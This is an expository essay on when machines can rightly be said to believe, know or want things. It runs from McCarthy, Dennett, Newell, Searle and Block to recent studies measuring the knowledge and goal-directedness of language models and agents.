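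Scores of this kind go out of date quickly. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a rerun of another test, in which a model must answer every variant of a question about what somebody believes or has been told. The best score in 2023 was 12.3, by GPT-4. GPT-5.5 has since scored 67.4, while people score 87.5.

### Applying the definitions to language models

A language model may handle the word "knows" well without knowing anything itself. Fierro and colleagues worked out how to test a model against each of five philosophical definitions of knowledge. Their example is whether Meta's Llama 3 knows that platypuses are mammals.

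One of the definitions, from Crispin Sartwell, counts any true belief as knowledge but sets a strict standard for belief. In the version by Fierro and colleagues, a model believes something only if it also believes everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. Llama 3 answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't lay eggs. These answers are inconsistent, so by this definition it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this if knowledge is defined as justified true belief, because it could explain step by step which features of mammals platypuses have.

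The strict definition again requires logical omniscience, this time as a condition for having any knowledge. No human being believes everything that follows from her beliefs, so nobody would know that platypuses are mammals either. The test is also too strict for Llama 3 because someone who says that mammals don't lay eggs usually means that they generally don't, and a zoologist might say the same. Fierro and colleagues allow for this with a weaker definition, based on J. L. Austin, which Llama 3 meets. It requires only that the relevant consequences are probably right.

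They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. When asked whether language models know anything at present, 54 per cent of the philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31 per cent saying no and 34 per cent saying yes. Part of the disagreement seems to be about what "know" means. About half of the computer scientists agreed that true belief is enough for knowledge, and about half of the philosophers disagreed. The most popular definition overall was based on intellectual virtue, and says that a person knows something if she gets it right because she was aiming at the truth. This definition is also one of the hardest to apply to a model, since a researcher would have to show whether the model was aiming at the truth when it answered.

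Justification is easier to test if one asks only whether a model's confidence responds properly to evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats a model's confidence as its degree of belief and varies the evidence in the question. Models were confident and accurate when the evidence was true and relevant. But irrelevant evidence, which should have made no difference, made them less confident and less accurate, and they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Such a model may have many true beliefs, but its confidence in them poorly reflects how well the evidence supports them.

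One can also assess what a model writes without deciding whether it has beliefs. *The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes treating a model's statements as claims to knowledge and asking whether the system had the evidence to make them. If a model without tracking data tells a customer that her package will arrive on Tuesday, the claim is unjustified even if the package does arrive that day. In that case, the customer who relied on the claim was in the same position as the man who looked at the stopped clock.

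## When it is correct to say that a machine believes or wants something

A company can check whether its chatbot had evidence for a delivery date without deciding whether the chatbot believes anything. But when an engineer tells a nurse that a hospital robot believed the main lift was out of order, she ascribes a belief to the robot. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for when such an ascription is correct. Most of these tests apply to a system's beliefs and goals together, because a belief on its own is compatible with almost any behaviour.

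### Conditions on a whole set of beliefs

McCarthy and Hayes did not try to define belief directly. They supposed that somebody has proposed a rule B, which lists what a machine believes in each of its possible states, and then asked questions about the rule:

- Are the beliefs consistent, and are they correct?
- Does the machine reason, so that it acquires new beliefs that follow from old ones?
- Does it observe, so that facts about the things connected to it cause it to believe them?
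- Does it act rationally, doing what it believes it should do?
- Does it communicate its beliefs in some language, or acquire beliefs that way?
- Does it have a fair variety of correct beliefs about its own beliefs?

If the answer to the first four is yes, McCarthy and Hayes would feel fully entitled to call B a reasonable notion of belief for that machine. They called these ideas tentative but insisted that nobody can test a single ascription alone. Suppose someone claims that the hospital robot believes Paris is the capital of France whenever its wheels are turning. The belief is true and nothing contradicts it, so the ascription can't be refuted on its own. But no observation gives the robot this belief and no action depends on it. By contrast, a status message causes the robot to believe that the main lift is out of order. The robot infers from this belief and its orders that it should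 take the service lift, and it does.

### The thermostat's three beliefs

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, distinguished when it is legitimate to say that a machine believes or wants something from when it is useful. It is legitimate if the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if the statement helps someone to understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it. Such statements are most straightforward for machines whose workings we know, but most useful for those we understand poorly.

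McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat, which he chose partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy to talk of machines believing or wanting things. It switches the heating on or off only when the room is a degree too cold or too warm. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on. The thermostat doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold" to believe that the room is too cold, because those are our words for its belief.

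A thermostat's beliefs come from observation and lead to actions that serve its goal, but it doesn't reason, so it would fail one of the four conditions from 1969. McCarthy still accepted describing it as having beliefs, though he admitted that this had little benefit. The main advantage is that the same description covers thermostats that measure temperature in different ways.

McCarthy found it helpful to ascribe beliefs to thermostats when the upstairs of his house got too hot. He reasoned that either the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the hot water and couldn't, because a valve was stuck. McCarthy pointed out that the system didn't know it had failed, and that a better one would have known and reported it. He thus used "believe", "try" and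 "know" both to look for the fault and to specify an improvement.

McCarthy argued that it can be useful to describe a program as believing or wanting things, even for someone who has its complete listing and could in principle predict its behaviour without doing so. His reasons were that the program's present state may be hidden, that a simulation may be a billion times too slow, and that no finite number of simulations proves a general statement about what the program will do. His example was a computer shared by many users that will not run one user's program. The computer may believe that he has used up his quota, that he has just had a turn, or that his program needs something unavailable. A technician can often test these hypotheses with little knowledge of the code.

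### Judging a rule instead of defining belief

We can say that a particular robot believes the main lift is out of order if and only if a certain field in its database holds 0. McCarthy called this a first-order structural definition. It fails for a robot that stores the information differently, and he thought that no such definition could cover all machines. He proposed a second-order definition, which consists of criteria for judging whether a rule for ascribing beliefs is a good one for a given machine in a given world.

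His criteria extend the questions from 1969. The beliefs should include some obvious consequences of one another and should not change too fast. The machine should believe what it asserts, unless we are also ascribing to it a goal that involves lying. And if two rules explain the behaviour and internal changes equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better. In some simple cases, the criteria give these results:

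| Proposed ascription | Result |
|---|---|
| In a cold room, the thermostat believes that the room is too cold | Good |
| It also believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo | Worse, because the extra belief explains nothing |
| In a cold room, it believes that the room is too hot and that furnaces cool rooms | Worse, because it takes two beliefs to explain what one already explains |
| A stone believes that it is lying where it should be | Worse than ascribing no beliefs, because the stone does nothing |

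If several rules are still reasonably good, McCarthy would say that the machine believes only what all of them agree on. He expected such disagreements to be small and compared the problem to a cryptogram, which almost never has two solutions unless it is very short. This is plausible for a robot with thousands of connected records, but a thermostat is so simple that different rules may fit it. McCarthy described a second rule for the thermostat, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and was not sure which rule was better.

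McCarthy also wanted to call a machine's output a deliberate action if different intentions would have led to a different output. In the real world, changing an intention would usually mean changing whatever caused it too, but in a simplified theory we can change one quantity and keep the rest fixed. If u depends on x, y and z, and u is 3 when all three are 1 but 5 when x alone is 2, then "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true in the theory. McCarthy compared this to two ski instructors who disagree about whether a pupil would have stayed up if he had bent his knees. They can settle it by watching a film, because they share a theory of skiing. He concluded that some concepts are exact within an approximate theory but seem to vanish when we try to define them by the complete state of the world. This would explain why "belief" is useful to an engineer who can't say exactly which electrical states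 it covers.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) approaches the question by describing three ways to predict what a chess computer will do, for example when its opponent has left a queen undefended.

- From the physical stance, one works out the effects of the electric currents by the laws of physics. For a chess move this would be a hopeless amount of work, but it is the way to predict that nothing will happen because the machine is unplugged.
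- From the design stance, one assumes that every part does what it is for and follows the program's instructions to the result.
- From the intentional stance, one assumes that the computer wants to win, has information about the position and will choose the most rational move. It will therefore take the queen.

One can change stances at will. A chess computer's opponent does best with the intentional stance, someone redesigning the program with the design stance, and a repairman with the physical stance. Dennett thought that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. He thought it was misplaced to worry about whether they "really" have beliefs, since anyone who speaks of an information store and goal specifications instead will make the same predictions.

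The intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour only as far as the system is well designed. If a chess computer regularly overlooks a certain kind of trap, its opponent has to add an exception to his predictions, and after enough exceptions he is predicting from the design stance. Dennett also denied that the intentional stance can explain intelligence, because it takes intelligence for granted. A theorist who says that one part of a brain sends another a message has taken out what Dennett called a "loan of intelligence", because something must understand the message. She repays it by replacing whatever reads the message with a mechanism that needs no understanding. Dennett thought AI research worked this way, and it is a good method for a designer, who can begin with "the robot should consider whether the lift is working" and then break this down into steps that a circuit can perform.

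McCarthy found Dennett's reasons for ascribing beliefs very similar to his own, but thought Dennett had credited chess programs with too much. The programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, such as that a certain kind of pawn is weak, and this accounted for many of their mistakes. McCarthy did not draw on Dennett at first, since he and Hayes had published their conditions two years before Dennett's article. He later did so in a small way, crediting Dennett with the introduction of the design stance in McCarthy (1990), *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*.

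### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson and David Lewis considered a harder case, in which the interpreter doesn't yet understand the subject's language. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson imagined a man called Kurt who accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. The sentence might mean that it is raining, and Kurt believes this, or it might mean that it is snowing, and Kurt has mistaken the rain for snow. The interpreter can't tell which from this sentence alone, because what someone says depends on both what he believes and what his words mean. Davidson's solution was to assume that speakers are right about most things, and to look for the meanings that make as many of their sentences true as possible.

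Lewis published an essay with the same title in 1974. He began with all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked what would determine Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Karl should believe roughly what we would believe given his experiences, and want roughly what we would want in his place, and these attitudes should give him good reasons for what he does. McCarthy's criteria are much like these, but his 1979 paper cites neither essay, though it cites other works by both philosophers.

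Davidson held that only creatures with a language have beliefs, which excludes the thermostat. In another paper, he argued that we could not define an artificial man's mental states in physical terms even if we knew exactly how the man was built. McCarthy answered that this argument rules out only first-order definitions.

Davidson and Lewis show designers how much an interpreter has to assume. We can sensibly suppose that Karl, the person being interpreted in Lewis's example, wants roughly what we would want, because he is human and was brought up as one. For a machine trained to maximise a score, this assumption may be badly wrong, and an interpreter who makes it may find familiar desires in the machine only because she assumed them.

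### The knowledge level

In his 1980 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published as a journal article in 1982, Allen Newell turned ascription into a description of computers. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, including circuits, logic and programs, and someone working at one level can largely ignore those below. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, proposed another level above the program. At this level, a system is an agent with a body that can act, some goals and some knowledge, and it follows one law, the principle of rationality:

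If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

He then defined knowledge as whatever one can ascribe to an agent so that this principle predicts its behaviour.

The principle often leaves several actions open, so Newell added more principles. If two actions lead to the same goal, the agent selects both as candidates. If it has two goals, it prefers an action that achieves both. Suppose the hospital robot knows that either lift will get the medicine to the fourth floor. Both lifts are candidates. If the robot also has the goal of arriving by noon and only the main lift is fast enough, we can predict that it will take the main lift.

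Even with such additions, the knowledge level is what Newell called radically incomplete. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a princess has to signal to her lover which of two doors to open, with a tiger behind one and a beautiful rival behind the other. Someone who knew everything the princess knows and wants still couldn't predict her signal. Newell's account also implies that agents know every consequence of what they know, which he accepted as an approximation. It works well for predicting that people can find their own bedrooms, but badly for predicting whether they remember a telephone number they have just looked up.

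This gives designers a language for writing specifications. "The robot must know which lifts are working" states what the program has to achieve and leaves open whether it uses a database, a map or a neural network. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich used the same idea to classify programs that learn. He held that a system learns at the knowledge level only if the description of what it knows changes. A robot that stores the routes it has already worked out gets faster, but by this standard it has not learned anything.

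Newell presented his proposal as an account of how AI researchers already treated knowledge. Unlike Dennett, he held that levels exist in the world and are "not just a point of view". For instance, most electronic circuits can't be described as performing logical operations, so whether a particular circuit can be described that way is a fact about the circuit. He likewise regarded the existence of the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that might turn out to be false.

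### Is the test too cheap?

According to the philosopher Stephen Stich, quoted in Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett's definition covers any object whose behaviour we can usefully predict by treating it as rational. Critics have objected that almost anything meets this definition. For example, a lectern's staying where it is could be explained by a belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to remain there. Dennett raised this example in "True Believers" (1981) and replied that ascribing the belief and desire doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. McCarthy's preference for ascribing fewer beliefs also counts against such ascriptions.

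This reply works for lecterns but not for thermostats. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat does help predict its behaviour, although knowing how it is wired would help just as much. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that the thermostat example refutes McCarthy's view. The study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, he wrote, so a theory that denies this is false. He noted that human beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or superstitious. If a piece of metal on the wall had beliefs too, he argued, then "the mind is everywhere", and AI could never tell us what distinguishes minds from other things.

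McCarthy (1980) replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* that he had ascribed beliefs to machines only where doing so is the best way for someone to express what they know about a system. A child who hears that a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot" learns something true and useful. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count to one, but a number system without them would be worse.

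The comparison is a good defence of including simple cases in a theory, but it works only if thermostats and people belong on the same scale, which Searle denied. McCarthy's other precaution, ascribing mental qualities one at a time, is more important in practice because it means that having one quality is no evidence of having the rest. A nurse who hears that the robot "knows" about a patient's allergy may assume that it also knows the allergy is dangerous and will speak up if a doctor orders the wrong drug. If the robot only stores the word "penicillin" in a field, the nurse's trust may be misplaced even if the engineer can legitimately say that the robot knows about the allergy.

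### The Chinese room

Searle's main target was the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this.

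Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, and they identify symbols only by shape. The people outside call the symbols they send in "questions" and the ones he returns "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

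Researchers at Berkeley replied that Searle is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. McCarthy distinguished the man, whom he called Mr. Hyde, from the process the man carries out in his head, which he called Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the process may.

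This reply is less strange than it sounds, because one computer can simulate another, and the simulated computer may play chess brilliantly even though the first computer's operating system has no rules for chess. What is true of a system that carries out a program is therefore not always true of the system it produces, so Searle can't safely infer that the whole system doesn't understand just because the man doesn't. But this doesn't show that Jekyll understands. McCarthy claimed only that Jekyll understands if he meets certain further requirements.

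Another group suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols would be connected to real hamburgers. Searle replied that he could sit inside the robot and receive symbols from the camera without knowing where they came from. This reply has the same weakness as his answer to Berkeley. But he was right that anyone who accepts the suggestion gives up the original claim, because a program plus the right connections to the world is more than a program.

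Searle concluded that any meaning in a computer's symbols is "solely in the minds" of those who program and use it. We could treat the stomach as processing information too. Kirsh (1983), in *Representation and Rationality*, argued against the general view that knowledge depends on the observer. He proposed robustness as the test of whether a state is real and held that states of knowledge could be as robust as any in science. Observers certainly do not decide which ascriptions succeed. If one engineer says that the robot believes the main lift is working and another says that it believes the opposite, they will predict different routes, and the robot can take only one. Ascriptions can therefore be objectively better or worse. Searle could accept that and still maintain that the robot's record means something only to the engineers.

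### Block's table

Searle's man follows a complicated program, whereas the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that hardly computes anything. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

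Imagine that programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but all the thinking was the programmers'. (McCarthy had mentioned a machine of this kind in 1956.)

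Nobody could build Block's machine, which looks up all its answers in a table. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a conversation with 20 turns would need 1,000^20, or 10^60, final answers, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Defenders of behavioural tests can therefore say that anything that passes in the real world must do something cleverer than looking up answers. Newell made a similar point about knowledge. It could be imagined as a table of what to do for each goal in each situation, but the table would have to be infinite, so an agent has to generate the entries as it needs them. This is a good reason to trust a long and varied test, but it doesn't refute Block, who needed only the possibility of such a machine to show that intelligence isn't the same thing as behaviour.

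*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine, which looks up its replies in a table of prepared conversations, lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. One might argue, for instance, that the machine couldn't report who won yesterday's match if its table was compiled last year. Block could connect the machine to a source of news, but then it would no longer just look up prepared conversations.

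The table shows designers why small tests are unreliable. A program with 500 stored answers will pass a test made up of those 500 questions, but its score is no evidence of how it will answer any other question. Designers can guard against this only by asking questions whose answers the program can't have stored, or by looking inside it.

### Belief without a commitment to consciousness

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes a way to keep using the word "believe" without settling these disputes. He compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to act and react as extraverts do, whatever goes on in the brain. Similarly, he thinks, to believe something is to be disposed to behave, think and feel in certain ways. Because feelings are included, a system with no conscious experience could on this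 view be at best a borderline believer.

For machines he therefore suggests a second concept, which he writes as "belief" with an asterisk. It requires the right dispositions to behave and to draw conclusions, and leaves open whether the machine is conscious. A language model has the starred belief that Paris is the capital of France if it meets roughly these conditions:

- It consistently says so when asked.
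- It often says so, or something that fits, when this is relevant to another answer.
- It rarely denies it or claims not to know.
- It usually draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter to what it is writing.
- All this stays fairly stable unless the model receives evidence to the contrary.

Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 met these conditions for well-known facts, such as the capital of France, but not in general. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. Newer models may well do better on such questions, but the same conditions apply to them.

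These conditions don't exclude Block's machine, which would give consistent answers and draw the right conclusions throughout its hour of conversation. Schwitzgebel accepts this kind of consequence for purely behavioural accounts, writing that on such a view even a block of balsa wood would have beliefs if it somehow always acted as a believer does. This is tolerable if an ascription is meant to predict what a system will do, and he recommends applying the conditions only as strictly as the purpose requires.

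Schwitzgebel's own example is a nurse's assistant robot that fetches pills from a drawer. Suppose someone moves the pills while the robot is away. It returns to the old drawer, finds it empty and asks whether somebody has moved them. People will naturally say that the robot thought the pills were there, which explains why it went to that drawer. Schwitzgebel expects that they will soon stop pronouncing the asterisk, and that asking whether such robots "really" believe things will come to seem like a philosopher's quibble. Dropping the asterisk may be harmless when the subject is pills, but it is riskier if people also conclude that the robot is conscious, because the behaviour that justified saying it "thought" something is not evidence of consciousness.

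## Measuring goals in language model agents

A robot that returns to an empty drawer is mistaken about where the pills are only if it was trying to fetch them. Its makers gave it that goal, so the goal is already known. It is harder to tell what a language model agent is trying to do. In such an agent, the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. A user states a goal in the prompt, but training may have left the model with other goals, or with little tendency to pursue the stated one.

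Behaviour alone is ambiguous evidence of a goal because the same acts usually fit several goals. The torpedo, for example, might have been aiming at a ship, its propeller or its noise. Failure is ambiguous too. If the robot comes back without the pills, it may have been unable to open the drawer, or it may have given up after one weak pull.

### From behaviour to reward

One approach to this problem is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to whatever may happen. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced in 2000, infers the reward function from the agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent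 gets from rewards to actions. A simple model is that the agent always takes the best action, perhaps with occasional random mistakes. Several reward functions usually fit the behaviour even if the model is right, and the inferred reward may be wrong if the model is wrong. Most methods assume, for instance, that people discount the future at a constant rate, whereas many experiments suggest that they give extra weight to the immediate present. An engineer using such a method might wrongly conclude that someone who keeps putting off the dentist doesn't care about her teeth.

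### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how strongly behaviour is directed at a goal, rather than which goal it is directed at. They start from Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system if this helps us predict what it does, and they turn the amount of help into a number. A utility function says how good each outcome would be for the agent. In simple form, the measure for a single decision is:

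goal-directedness = average log probability of the agent's choices if it is pursuing the utility − average log probability of the same choices if it is choosing at random

Calculating the first term requires predicting what an agent with this utility would do. To allow for an agent that sometimes fails, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence, make the predicted behaviour as random as each level allows, and use the level that best predicts the real behaviour.

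In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. It can smell where the cheese is, and it goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is therefore "towards the cheese, with probability 0.8". Using natural logarithms, its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random choice gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. Other mice would score as follows:

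| Goes towards the cheese | Pursuing cheese | Choosing at random | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% of the time | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 20% of the time | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |

A mouse that usually avoids the cheese scores as high as one that usually approaches it, because neither pattern is likely to be an accident. (One can give the avoiding mouse a negative score instead.) A mouse that always turns left scores 0, even though it is perfectly predictable, because supposing it wants cheese doesn't help predict what it does. The score is also 0 for any outcome the agent can't influence, and doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score.

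An agent gets a lower score for goal-directedness when its goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the area, the score of an agent that behaved perfectly went down, because many other ways of behaving would also have got it there.

The result depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. The measure also doesn't separate effort from ability. For example, a mouse with a bad cold might want the cheese very much and still go the right way only 80 per cent of the time.

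### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random actions) / (best result its abilities allow − result of random actions)

One task is to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the highest possible tower. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure a block any number of times, but every measurement contains a random error. Suppose towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, and a model would average 18 cm if it measured as well as it can, but actually averages 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A less capable model that could average only 16 cm, and does, scores 1.

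Everitt and colleagues measured what a model can do by giving it each part of the task separately. In one test, they asked it only to estimate the height of a block, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would build if it made errors of that size in the full task. In other tests, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build these towers while some actions went wrong and passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work, or do all of this without being told the heights.

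Most of the eight models tested from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly but did no better than other models when it also had to work out which towers to build. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

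The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. It is less clear that the score measures how much the model pursues its goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block 20 times. The method also assumes that models make a full effort on the small tasks. A model that measured each block only once in both settings would seem to have poor abilities and could score 1, even if it could have done much better.

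### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights, and probed its activations. The model received a grid as text, with one token for each square, and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and their wall density ranged from 0 (an open grid) to 1 (a maze without loops). For each of the 30 combinations of size and density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

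The model could always see the whole grid. When part of the grid was hidden, even the more powerful GPT-5.1 needlessly retraced its steps and walked towards known dead ends, so failures in those trials would have been weak evidence about a model's goals.

When the model could see the full grid, the share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open grids to 66.6 per cent in mazes. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model's moves depended on the task rather than on a bias towards, say, moving right.

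Arghal and colleagues then added a key to some grids:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, one with a useless key | 71.4% | 67.3% |

The model therefore handled a necessary intermediate goal without difficulty. But it also collected a useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and on grids without a door, 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When it had a choice of two paths, it favoured the one with the key. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of these runs, against 75.5 per cent on identical grids without a key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys help people progress in games, and that this association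 competed with the goal in the prompt.

### What the probes found

A wrong move may come from a wrong belief. If the goal is above the agent but the model represents it as to the left, moving left is a sensible way to pursue it. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. They called the result a cognitive map, Tolman's term for what rats learn about a maze.

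Before the model wrote out its reasoning, a small neural network used as a probe identified roughly 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly. A simpler, linear probe identified only 39 per cent on 11-by-11 grids. The resulting map was blurred and often showed several neighbouring squares as the goal, but even on the largest grids, the most likely positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones. After the reasoning, the map's accuracy dropped from 75 to 60 per cent.

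Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent using those from after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right more often using the activations from before the reasoning, but still only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the grid and a rough longer plan towards the next move.

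They also compared the model's moves with the decoded maps. On average, 82.5 per cent of all moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. They take this as evidence that many failures came from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The comparison is a good way to distinguish these causes, but the 57.9 per cent needs a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually lead closer to the goal, so some wrong moves would count as optimal by chance on any map that put the goal in slightly the wrong place. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded maps, which suggests that the model was using information the probes had missed.

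To test whether the model's representations influenced its moves, the researchers replaced its activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was in a different position. This changed the moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer. Replacing them in a single layer, at the tokens used for the probes, had no effect. The researchers conclude that their findings support describing the model as goal-directed, but the causal link between its representations and its behaviour remains to be established.

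These probes found where the model represented the goal square to be. That representation has the direction of fit of a belief, so the probes also don't show that the model wanted to reach the square. The evidence that reaching it was the model's goal still comes mainly from its moves.

### Coarse and unspecified goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. It might also be satisfied with cream cheese. One can always describe the goal more finely, and a researcher who tests for "cheese" has already chosen a description. They conclude that a score measures how well a researcher's model fits a system, not a property of the system alone.

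As with the torpedo, an experiment can rule out some of these goals, for instance by offering the mouse cream cheese. The experiment with the useless key did this by separating reaching the goal from collecting keys on the way. A designer only needs to distinguish between goals that would lead to different behaviour where the agent will be used.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that most measures treat an agent as if it were alone. Suppose two mice compete for a piece of cheese and one of them walks away from it. The other has to decide whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell, and its best move depends on the answer. Calculations that account for this quickly become too large to carry out. This is a practical objection to existing measures, and it is serious for agents that work in teams.

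They are equally sceptical about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance. This shows that networks can do the same task with very different weights, but it has little bearing on the grid-world study, whose probes read the activations of a single network while it worked.

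### The limits of behavioural evidence

Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent is trying to achieve may be unable to predict what it will do in new circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It has learned precisely how ordinary patients respond, including how the results vary with blood pressure. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that controls blood pressure. Two world models, or accounts of what causes what, fit everything the system has learned so far. Their equations imply these success rates:

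| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, on either world model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, on the first world model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, on the second world model | 80% | 40% |

The system will choose B for ordinary patients whichever model it has, so no amount of data about how it treats them will show which model that is. For patients on the drug, it will choose B if it has the first model and A if it has the second.

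Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out at least one action after a known change of this sort. Watching the system in several environments helps. If the system learns only that something has changed, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any action from its past behaviour.

These results assume that the system always does what it believes is best and that its goal is the intended one. In the example, the system could believe that B is up to 40 percentage points worse than A for patients on the drug. Suppose instead that the system has learned its own idea of health, which counts as healthy at least 90 per cent of the patients the doctors consider healthy. The observer can then be sure only that the system believes B is no more than 64 points worse. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, they can learn nothing from the system's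 behaviour about what it will choose.

This is a strong reason to look inside a system. A researcher who could see which of the two world models the system had would know which treatment it would choose. The maps from the grid-world study are a modest step toward this, but they were blurred even though the prompt contained the whole grid.

### Do preferences stay the same?

A goal helps predict behaviour only if it persists when the prompt is reworded or the task changes. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that language models represent the world, but leave open whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals.

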